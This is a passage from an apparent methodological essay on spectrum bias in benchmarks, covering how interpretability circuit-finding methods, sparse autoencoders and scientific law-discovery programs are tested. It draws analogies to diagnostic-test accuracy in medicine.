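Other researchers had already worked out this circuit by hand. ACDC kept 68 connections, all in the hand-found circuit, and recovered all five types of component. This 2023 result shows that ACDC had few false positives, but not that it had high sensitivity. Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-found circuit has 262 connections, so ACDC found about 26% of them. Some of the 262 may not matter, because that version links every member of one group of components to every member of the next.

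The result also comes from a single threshold. To compare settings across all thresholds, Conmy and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUROC), which here measures how well ACDC ranks circuit connections above the others. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ACDC scored 0.85 on the greater-than task when it judged each removal by the change in all the network's predictions. It scored 0.46 when it judged removals by the probability of a correct ending, which is how it got the 68 connections. (The researchers drew the curves pessimistically, so 0.46 is not necessarily worse than guessing.)

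A program with a good AUROC can still return many false positives, because circuits are such a small part of the network. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. On the greater-than task it would return about 210 of the 262 circuit connections and about 3,170 others, so only 6% of the connections it returned would belong to the circuit.

### Errors in the hand-found circuits

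Circuits found by hand are mostly clear-cut cases. Researchers usually choose a clearly defined behaviour because its circuit will be easier to interpret, and a circuit can serve as a reference only if somebody managed to work it out. A task that a network spreads over hundreds of components is therefore unlikely to be in the test.

The hand-found circuits also contain mistakes. For a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the original researchers listed two attention heads that turned out not to matter on the test prompts and missed another that they later added. ACDC left out the first two and found the third. Scoring it strictly against the original list would count these correct results as errors.

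In the indirect object task, the model reads a sentence such as "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave a drink to" and should continue with "John". The circuit researchers found by hand uses 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. On its own, it favors the right name by a margin of 3.24, against 4.11 for the whole network, so it probably leaves something out. With a high threshold, ACDC found nine heads, all in that circuit. With a lower threshold, it also found heads in the circuit that work against the right answer, along with a number of heads outside it. Nobody knows how many of the heads outside the circuit ACDC included by mistake and how many the researchers missed.

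ACDC also automates the procedure that people had used to find the circuits, so it can make the same mistakes they could. Suppose either of two heads is enough to trigger the next step. Removing one changes nothing, because the other still works. ACDC therefore discards the head it tests first and keeps the other, as Conmy and colleagues confirmed on a toy network. A person who tested one component at a time could make the same error, and the comparison would count the shared error as agreement.

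### Networks with a planted circuit

A tester can avoid these doubts by building a network around a known circuit. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler of the same name, which turns a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of a transformer. The program specifies the circuit, so the tester knows it for certain. But the resulting networks are less realistic. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, unlike those of a trained network.

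This difference affected how best to run ACDC. The table gives its AUROC with two ways of disabling a connection.

| Task | Network | Signal set to zero | Signal from another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | Tracr | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Computing proportions | Tracr | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Python documentation | Small trained model | 0.91 | 0.98 |

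Setting signals to zero gave perfect results on both Tracr networks but worse results on all three tasks in trained networks. Anyone who chose between the two settings using the planted circuits would have picked the wrong one for trained networks. This is probably because zero is an ordinary signal in a Tracr network but an abnormal one in a trained network.

InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that are more realistic, but whose circuits are known with slightly less certainty. Gupta and colleagues assign each step of a known circuit to components of a new network. During training, they repeatedly replace a component's signal with its signal from another input. They train the network so that its output changes as the known circuit's would if the component belongs to the circuit, and stays the same otherwise. The trained networks' weights are distributed much like those of ordinary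 networks. However, setting supposedly unused components to zero still affected the output, so the planted circuits may not fully describe how the networks compute it.

On 16 of these networks, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. The two had performed about equally on circuits found by hand. ACDC's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of EAP-IG, an improved version of edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of every replacement at once, which is much faster than trying each one. EAP-IG combines estimates from several points between the two inputs.

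Plain EAP did badly, possibly because of how the circuits were planted. Gupta and colleagues trained each network until it matched its circuit perfectly on the validation data, and found that this left very small gradients, so a method that depends on gradients may do worse on these networks than on a real model.

Scores on planted circuits are now high. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 25 planted cases and tested it on 16 others, where its median AUROC was 0.946. Another method, adapted from research on explaining graph networks, scored 0.950. They limit their conclusions to planted circuits. They also selected their cases, because they tried to plant circuits from 30 further programs and kept only the eight that passed a check on the result. If circuits that are hard to plant are also hard to find, this selection would make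 the test easier.

### Networks with no circuit to find

As a negative control, Conmy and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, which destroyed its ability to do the task. They then used each method to search for a subnetwork that reproduced the original behaviour. All the methods did worse on the shuffled networks, as they should, but subnetwork probing and a third method, which ranks components by importance, still made some progress, particularly when they set signals to zero. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are more likely to find circuits that do not exist.

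Random networks were a bigger problem for sparse autoencoders, which are used to find the concepts a network represents rather than a circuit. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the activity of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the activity from that list. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, corresponds to one concept.

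Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. To score each feature, they had a language model describe it from texts that activated it. A language model was then given texts with certain words marked and used the description to judge which markings were correct. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the layer's activity were also often similar.

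Heap and colleagues also fed a trained network random noise in place of each word. Features from that network scored close to chance, so the scoring procedure can give a low score.

The descriptions of features from random networks may well be accurate. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a feature that is active on only one word is easy to describe, but the description doesn't show what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few words in every layer, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Measuring how closely features are tied to particular words can separate trained from random networks when the usual scores cannot.

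Earlier studies had more favourable results. Description scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and sparse autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models than in their largest. The check itself therefore shows a spectrum effect, because it works on small networks but can fail on larger ones.

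*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that the problem also affects other methods, including some that intervene on the network. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting the uncertainty.

### From planted circuits to larger language models

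Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared circuit-finding methods on one planted circuit and on four language models in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Two of the four tasks, arithmetic and identifying indirect objects, were already popular with researchers. They chose the other two, school science questions and multiple-choice questions about colours, because hardly anyone had studied them.

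Nobody knows the true circuits in the language models, so the benchmark measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour. Let m be the margin by which the model prefers the right answer. The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m of the circuit − m with every component replaced) / (m of the whole network − m with every component replaced)

A value of 1 means that the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the whole network does. Each method produces circuits of many sizes, and its score is the average distance between f and 1, so lower is better. The table shows some of the results.

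| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC) | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| EAP, average signals | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| EAP, matching prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
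| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the inputs version of EAP-IG did best overall. On Llama-3.1, its distance was 0.01 or less on the two popular tasks, but 0.14 on the colour questions, 0.11 on the easy science questions and 0.22 on the harder ones. The model, method and scoring rule were the same, so this is a spectrum effect, although the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in popularity. The circuit for indirect objects was not harder to find in a larger model, since the method's distance was 0.03 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Llama-3.1, which has about 70 times as many parameters.

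The averaging makes all these scores look better because half of the weight goes to circuits that contain more than half of the network's connections. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly every method has recovered the behaviour by that size. Small circuits are the hard cases, and they are also the ones researchers want.

The benchmark also tested whether sparse autoencoder features help locate a particular concept inside a model. They did no better than the network's ordinary neurons. A method trained with the concept as its target did best.

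Newer methods have improved on some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One entry discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. It matched or beat the earlier methods on indirect objects in three of the four models, with distances of 0.01 to 0.02. It did worse than plain EAP on colour questions in Llama-3.1, with a distance of 0.45 against 0.09, though that test has only 50 questions.

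Which method ranks first also depends on the measure. When entries were scored by the average of f itself, one that combined four methods did best on GPT-2, with a score of 2.43. Its circuits therefore preferred the right answer far more strongly than the whole network did, which can happen when a circuit omits components that work against that answer. Such a circuit is useful for finding components that help with a task, but it describes the network poorly.

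Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, tests sets of components together to deal with backups, which take over when the main components fail. GPT-2's indirect object circuit contains backup heads of this kind. Tested separately, the backup heads had an effect of 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14. When the researchers also held later components at their normal values, the main heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60. On the benchmark's public test, JuntaLearner came closer to the whole network's behaviour than MAttr, another method from 2026. It also did better on two measures introduced by its developers: how much damage removing a circuit causes, and how far that damage is confined to the target task.

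### Whether the best method stays the best

If methods ranked the same on planted and natural cases, easy cases could still be used to choose between them, even if those cases overstated each method's accuracy. The benchmark allows a rough check because seven methods have scores on the planted circuit and on all four natural tests in the table. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated.

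| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Indirect objects in one language model and in another | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Indirect objects and easy science questions | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Planted circuit and the four natural tests | 0.47 to 0.67 |

The ranking of the methods barely changes between language models on the same task. It changes more between tasks, and the planted circuit predicts the ranking on a language model somewhat less well than a different task does. These figures are imprecise because there are only seven methods, several of them closely related.

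Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. On the planted circuit, EAP did slightly better when it replaced signals with averages than when it took them from matching prompts. On the natural tasks, matching prompts usually did much better. But the natural tests also use matching prompts to score the circuits, which Mueller and colleagues expected to favour methods that do the same. The planted test lacks this bias because it compares connections with a known answer. Separating the effect of the scoring from other differences between the tests would require scoring the planted circuits for faithfulness as well.

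The planted circuit was still useful for finding weak methods. Two methods that score whole components rather than connections did poorly both on it and on the natural tasks. The planted circuit was much less useful for choosing among the rest. On it, information flow routes, which compares components' signals without intervening on any of them, tied with the inputs version of EAP-IG at 0.71. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1, information flow routes did worse than random choice, while EAP-IG was almost perfect.

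Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis", because a method that fails on such small networks should not be trusted on large ones. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each replacement instead of estimating it, is a possible exception. It scored below random choice on the planted circuit but had the best score on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, though it did badly on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer prompts because it is slow, and a single planted network is a noisy test, since random choice scored 0.44 on it instead of 0.5. One failure on a planted circuit is therefore a reason to test a method on more planted circuits, but not enough to reject it.

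## Designing a rediscovery test with a realistic mix of problems

A clinic can get a realistic mix of cases without knowing the mix in advance by enrolling every patient with suspicious symptoms for three months, whereas a developer who picks 100 equations from a physics textbook gets whatever mix the textbook contains. Most of medicine's rules against spectrum bias have counterparts in law discovery. Several recent benchmarks follow one or two of these counterparts, but none seems to follow them all.

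### Choosing a source before choosing problems

Testers can apply the principle of consecutive patient enrollment by choosing a source of problems and using everything in it. For example, a tester could use every dataset that researchers bring to a university's statistics service in one year, and write down the criteria for excluding any before looking at them. Datasets are a better source than published laws because a law is published only after somebody has found it. A collection of published laws therefore resembles a register of patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

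Kahlmeyer and colleagues put 10,000 formulas in the public part of their benchmark. Of these, 5,303 are random and 3,757 come from collections of integer sequences, so over 90% have no particular connection to natural science. Another 211 come from a Wikipedia article on equations named after people. Taking every equation from a defined source prevents cherry-picking, but an equation has to be famous to appear in this one.

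The choice of test problems is even narrower for partial differential equations, which describe change in space and time. According to the review *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026), developers commonly test their methods on a few famous equations, and the field has no widely adopted benchmark.

*Unsatz* comes closest to consecutive enrolment. It fixed the random seeds before testing any model, then used the first four systems that met its conditions in each of 20 domains. This meant nobody could drop a system because a favoured model had failed on it. The procedure is sound, but it samples from an invented population of systems.

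Replacing famous problems with hard ones would not make the mix realistic either. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 difficult scans and called the set "deliberately spectrum-biased". Radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%, while the best of five AI models from August 2025 scored 30%. A set like this separates strong readers from weak ones, but it can't show how often a radiologist is wrong in routine work.

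Publishing the list of problems in advance also makes it harder to hide bad results. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, examined studies that used machine learning to detect brain disorders. Reported accuracy tended to fall as samples grew, even though more data should improve it. They attribute this to overfitting and to small studies with poor results going unpublished. Their statistical correction gave plausible limits on accuracy for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. For autism it gave a limit of 87%, with an interval of 80 to 93%, while a later study of 1,026 people reported 75%. Because such corrections can be wrong, it is safer to report every result than to estimate the missing ones afterwards.

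### Datasets with no law to find

Kahlmeyer and colleagues assume that every dataset has a compact underlying formula. Huang and colleagues include only problems with an established law, and *Unsatz* keeps a system only if its true equations predict well once fitted to feasible experiments. These conditions make scoring possible, but they exclude the cases where a method should return nothing.

Some testers remove such cases on purpose. *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a test set from which experts dropped data on social behaviour and on decisions in games, because these were unlikely to yield universal laws. The experts were probably right, but a scientist with a new dataset often can't tell whether it will yield a law, and may run the program anyway.

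Some of the 122 real datasets in SRBench may have no compact law. Nobody knows which, so researchers can use the datasets to measure how well a formula predicts, but not how often a method reports a law that isn't there.

A tester can create guaranteed negatives by shuffling the output column of a real dataset. This keeps the same values in every column but destroys any relationship between the inputs and the output, so the right answer is a constant. It is also worth including data whose output depends on the inputs but follows no short formula, such as the output of a large neural network with random weights. For such data, a sound method should report that no formula of reasonable length fits.

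Including irrelevant measurement channels is a milder control. *Unsatz* warns models that some channels may be uninformative, yet 115 of 127 final models for systems with such channels included predictions for at least one of them. Some of these channels were altered copies of a real signal rather than noise, and the scoring ignored them, so predicting them was a less serious mistake than claiming a false law.

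Negative controls need checking too. *From Data to Laws* lists five systems as having no conservation law, and only the chaotic Lorenz system is a clean example:

- The double pendulum has no friction in the simulation, so it conserves energy.
- The restricted three-body problem, in which a small object moves under the gravity of two large ones, conserves a quantity called the Jacobi integral.
- Burgers' equation and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation both conserve the average over space in these simulations, although it is zero in every run, so there is little to discover.

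The method returned no law for any of the five, and the paper counts this as five correct answers. On a stricter count, the method missed the laws of the pendulum and the three-body problem, which would make its recovery rate four out of six instead of four out of four.

### Hiding where the data came from

A rediscovery test can be blinded, much as a medical test is read blind, by hiding the identity of the law from both the program and the people who run it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues' website does this for their 1,000 secret formulas. It shuffles the problems, rows and variables for each participant, accepts answers to each batch only once, and returns only overall scores. But participants then can't see which secret problems their program fails on. Scores for three or four broad groups of problems would show much more at little risk.

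*From Data to Laws* shows how knowing the answer can influence a method's design. Its pipeline searches for polynomials in systems whose conserved quantity is known to be polynomial, and adds logarithms for the one system whose conserved quantity contains them. Nobody could choose the terms this way for a system whose conserved quantity is unknown.

Hiding the variables' names also removes clues that a language model could legitimately use, so it is best to run each problem both with and without the names, as PhysGym allows, and publish both results.

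### When the benchmark and the program share a source

A program can have access to the answer even if it has never been given the test case. Some programs for diagnosing rare diseases compare a patient's symptoms with disease profiles in a database called the Human Phenotype Ontology. The entries in those profiles cite their sources, which are often published case reports, and developers build test cases from the same kind of report. The program may therefore be comparing a patient's symptoms with a profile based partly on that same patient.

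Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, measured the effect on 991 patients from 154 publications. They scored each diagnosis as 1 if the right disease came first in the program's list, ½ if it came second, ⅓ if it came third, and so on. They kept the patients' symptoms the same and changed only the database:

| Version of the database | Average score |
|---|---|
| Last release before it cited the patient's case report | 0.26 |
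| First release that cited the report | 0.84 |
| The same release without the entries citing the report | 0.05 |

Adding unrelated papers from the same period raised the score by only 0.002, so general growth of the database cannot explain the jump.

The drop from 0.84 to 0.05 somewhat overstates the dependence, because removing an entry also removed facts that other papers supported. When Ahmed and colleagues counted only entries whose sole citation was the patient's own report, the estimated effect fell from 0.79 to 0.37, which is still large enough to make a mediocre program look good.

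Law-finding programs run the same risk when their formula libraries, training examples or searchable papers come from the textbooks that supplied the test. In *Coupled Harness--Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026), the developers inspected their program's library for formulas specific to the benchmark and screened the synthetic training formulas for overlap. However, they developed the library on the same problems that served as their main test, so their results on two other benchmarks, which they kept out of development, are better evidence.

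Ahmed and colleagues recommend separating patients, evidence and time. For a law, this means removing the papers that report it from everything the program can consult and, in a historical test, giving the program only the knowledge available before the discovery. Nobody can reliably delete a paper from a language model's memory, so the safest laws to test it on are those published after its training data ended, as in SciGame.

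### Groups of problems and missing answers

A tester should decide in advance how to group the problems, for example by formula length, noise and familiarity, and report the results for each group separately, as Huang and colleagues did for familiarity. In *Unsatz*, nine models together solved 71% of one class of changing systems when the equations had no hidden variables, but 23% when they had at least one. Readers who know how often their own systems have hidden variables can weight the two rates by that frequency. If nine in ten do, the expected success rate is about 28%.

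Crashes, timeouts and unusable formulas should count as failures, because leaving them out helps unreliable programs most. On the 64 systems without built-in randomness, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash solved 13 and gave 10 invalid answers. Dropping the invalid answers would raise its success rate from 20% to 24%. GPT 6 Astra gave two invalid answers, so its rate would rise only from 61% to 63%.

A deliberate answer of "no law found" is different from a crash. It counts as a miss if the dataset has a law, but it doesn't mislead anyone as a wrong formula would. Existing benchmarks give methods little reason to answer this way. In Huang and colleagues' tests, every model returned a usable formula in at least 90% of its runs, and *Unsatz* scores a missing answer the same as a wrong model. A tester should therefore report four counts: right formulas, wrong formulas, deliberate refusals and technical failures.

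### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a program recovers 95% of textbook laws, 60% of partly familiar laws and 15% of unfamiliar laws in noisy data.

| Kind of problem | Recovery rate | Share of benchmark | Share of real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 95% | 80% | 10% |
| Partly familiar | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Unfamiliar and noisy | 15% | 5% | 60% |

On the benchmark, the program's overall recovery rate is 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.05 × 15%, or about 86%. In real work, the same program's rate is 0.10 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.60 × 15%, or 36.5%.

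Now suppose that half of all datasets contain no law, and that the program claims to find one in 20% of those. When a dataset does contain a law, the program either finds it or makes no claim. Of 1,000 datasets, 500 have a law, and the program finds it in about 183. It also makes 100 false claims about the other 500, so about 65% of its claims are right. A user who assumed that the program finds 86% of laws, as it did on the benchmark, would have expected 81% of its claims to be right.

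The share of correct claims depends heavily on the program returning no formula when it misses a law. If it returned a wrong formula each time instead, it would make 600 claims and only 30% would be right. If it returns nothing for missed laws, lowering the rate of false claims from 20% to 5% would make 88% of claims right, a bigger gain than raising the recovery rate to 86%.

A benchmark with the first mix must be very large to support this calculation. Out of 100 problems, only five would be unfamiliar and noisy. If a method solves one of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such problems is about 1% to 72%, and that rate gets 60% of the weight. If it solves 15 out of 100 such problems, the interval is 9% to 23%. A test should therefore include many problems of the kinds that matter most, and adjust the weights afterwards.

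### When nobody knows the real mix

The shares of each kind of problem in real work are guesses in this example, because nobody can sample undiscovered laws, and the result depends on the shares chosen.

Researchers only have to guess the features of the laws themselves, such as their length and whether they exist at all. They can measure the noise in their datasets and count the variables and rows without knowing the laws.

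When the mix of problems is uncertain, a tester can report a range of results. Suppose textbook-like problems make up 0 to 20% of real work and unfamiliar, noisy ones 40 to 80%. The program's recovery rate then lies between 24% and 49%, which rules out a rate of 86%. If 25 to 75% of datasets contain a law, between 29% and 88% of the program's claims are right. That range is too wide to help much in deciding whether to believe a particular formula.

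Choosing between programs can be easier, because a program that does better on every kind of problem is better for any mix. But a rival that recovered 70%, 50% and 30% of the three kinds would score lower on the benchmark (65% against 86%) and higher in real work (40% against 36.5%). Separate results for each kind let users see which program suits their problems, even if they know the mix only roughly.

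### Whether accuracy carries over to another setting

Reweighting also assumes that a program does equally well on a given kind of problem, such as noisy ones, wherever the problems come from. Medical researchers have tested the equivalent assumption by comparing the same test in family practice and in hospitals, and the results are mixed. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues point out in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* that neither the size nor the direction of the difference is certain.

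Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied with how common the disease was. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. It would therefore be 3 to 15 points lower in a clinic where 40% of patients have the disease than in one where 10% do.

Sometimes only one of the two measures carries over from one setting to another. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* compares 11 ways of ruling out a blood clot in the lung. Sensitivity was above 93% in every setting, but specificity ranged from 67% down to 8%, and was lower where clots were more common. By contrast, *Development and external validation of a faecal immunochemical test-based prediction model* reports that a model for predicting bowel cancer performed almost equally well in patients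 referred from primary care (area under the curve 0.91) and from hospitals (0.93). Both groups had been referred for a colonoscopy, so they may have been more alike than patients in the two settings usually are.

Calprotectin, a stool protein that signals an inflamed bowel, is a useful example because the evidence changed. Freeman, Willis and colleagues (2018) report in *Was evidence on test accuracy from secondary care enough* that NICE, which issues guidance to Britain's health service, approved the test for family doctors solely on evidence from hospitals. This was a concern because *Faecal calprotectin to detect inflammatory bowel disease* found a sensitivity of 95% across all settings but 72% in the one comparable study from primary care. That study may have missed the clearest cases, since doctors could have referred those patients without testing them.

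*Test accuracy of faecal calprotectin for inflammatory bowel disease*, a larger study of 5,970 tests from British family practices, found that the sensitivity had carried over after all, at 93%. The true figure may be lower, because the study relied on diagnoses recorded within six months, and patients who tested negative were less likely to get a referral that could reveal a missed case. But only 8% of positive results were correct, because few of the patients had the disease.

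Even within one setting, the way a case is described can affect accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, rewrote medical questions in patients' own words and added distractions, such as a mistaken self-diagnosis. GPT-5's average accuracy fell from 74% to 68%. Another rewriting method, which did not target the features of real consultations, left it almost unchanged. The distractions were designed to mislead, so the drop may be larger than real patients would cause.

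An experiment in *Unsatz* shows how grouping can mislead. Four models solved 75% of the changing systems without hidden variables, but 11% of the 18 systems that had them. When the developers supplied measurements of every hidden variable in those 18, the success rate rose only to 24%. Hidden variables were more a sign of a difficult system than the cause of the difficulty, so a laboratory could not expect a 75% success rate just from installing extra sensors.

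Reweighted figures are therefore estimates and need to be checked. A tester could compare a program's results on unfamiliar, noisy problems from two unrelated fields. If the program recovers 15% of the laws in one field and 40% in the other, "unfamiliar, noisy problems" is too broad a group, and a single figure for it would be misleading.

### When checking a formula is cheap

Unlike most diagnoses, a proposed law makes predictions that anyone can test on fresh data. If checks are quick, a scientist may not mind that many of the formulas are wrong. The cautious program in the invented example makes about 283 claims to find 183 laws, so at one day per check, each law found takes about a day and a half of checking. The version that always answers takes more than three days per law, which may still be acceptable. If each check takes a year of telescope time, neither version is attractive.

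Checking removes false claims, but it can't recover the laws that a program missed. In the same example, the cautious program reports no law for about 718 datasets, and 44% of those contain one. Anyone who concluded that there was no law to find in these datasets would often be wrong.

The fresh data must also come from new conditions. In one *Unsatz* task, DeepSeek revised its model of two competing populations and reduced the error on its existing data by 76%. But the error on the hidden tests, which had to be below 0.1 to pass, rose from 0.29 to 126.

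Even data from new conditions may not distinguish two formulas. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x, which are almost identical when x is large. At x = 1,000 the logarithm changes the result by less than one part in 100,000, so slight noise would hide it. Failing to distinguish the formulas matters if the scientist wants an explanation and not only good predictions.

### What textbook tests are still good for

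Testing on textbook laws can quickly rule out a bad program, just as testing on clear cases can rule out a bad medical test. A program that fails on all of 20 easy problems probably recovers fewer than about 14% of such problems, and there is seldom reason to expect it to do better on hard ones. Textbook problems are also easy to generate and have undisputed answers, so they are useful for finding bugs and checking that a new version still works.

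They are much less useful for choosing among programs that pass. *Unsatz* compares language models with nine older methods, including PySR. Most textbook tests of symbolic regression use problems that don't involve change over time. On 16 such problems, the older methods together solved 10, while GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 9 each. On 48 systems that change over time, the older methods together solved 4, GPT 6 Astra solved 30 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 22. A developer who used only the first kind of problem would have missed this difference.
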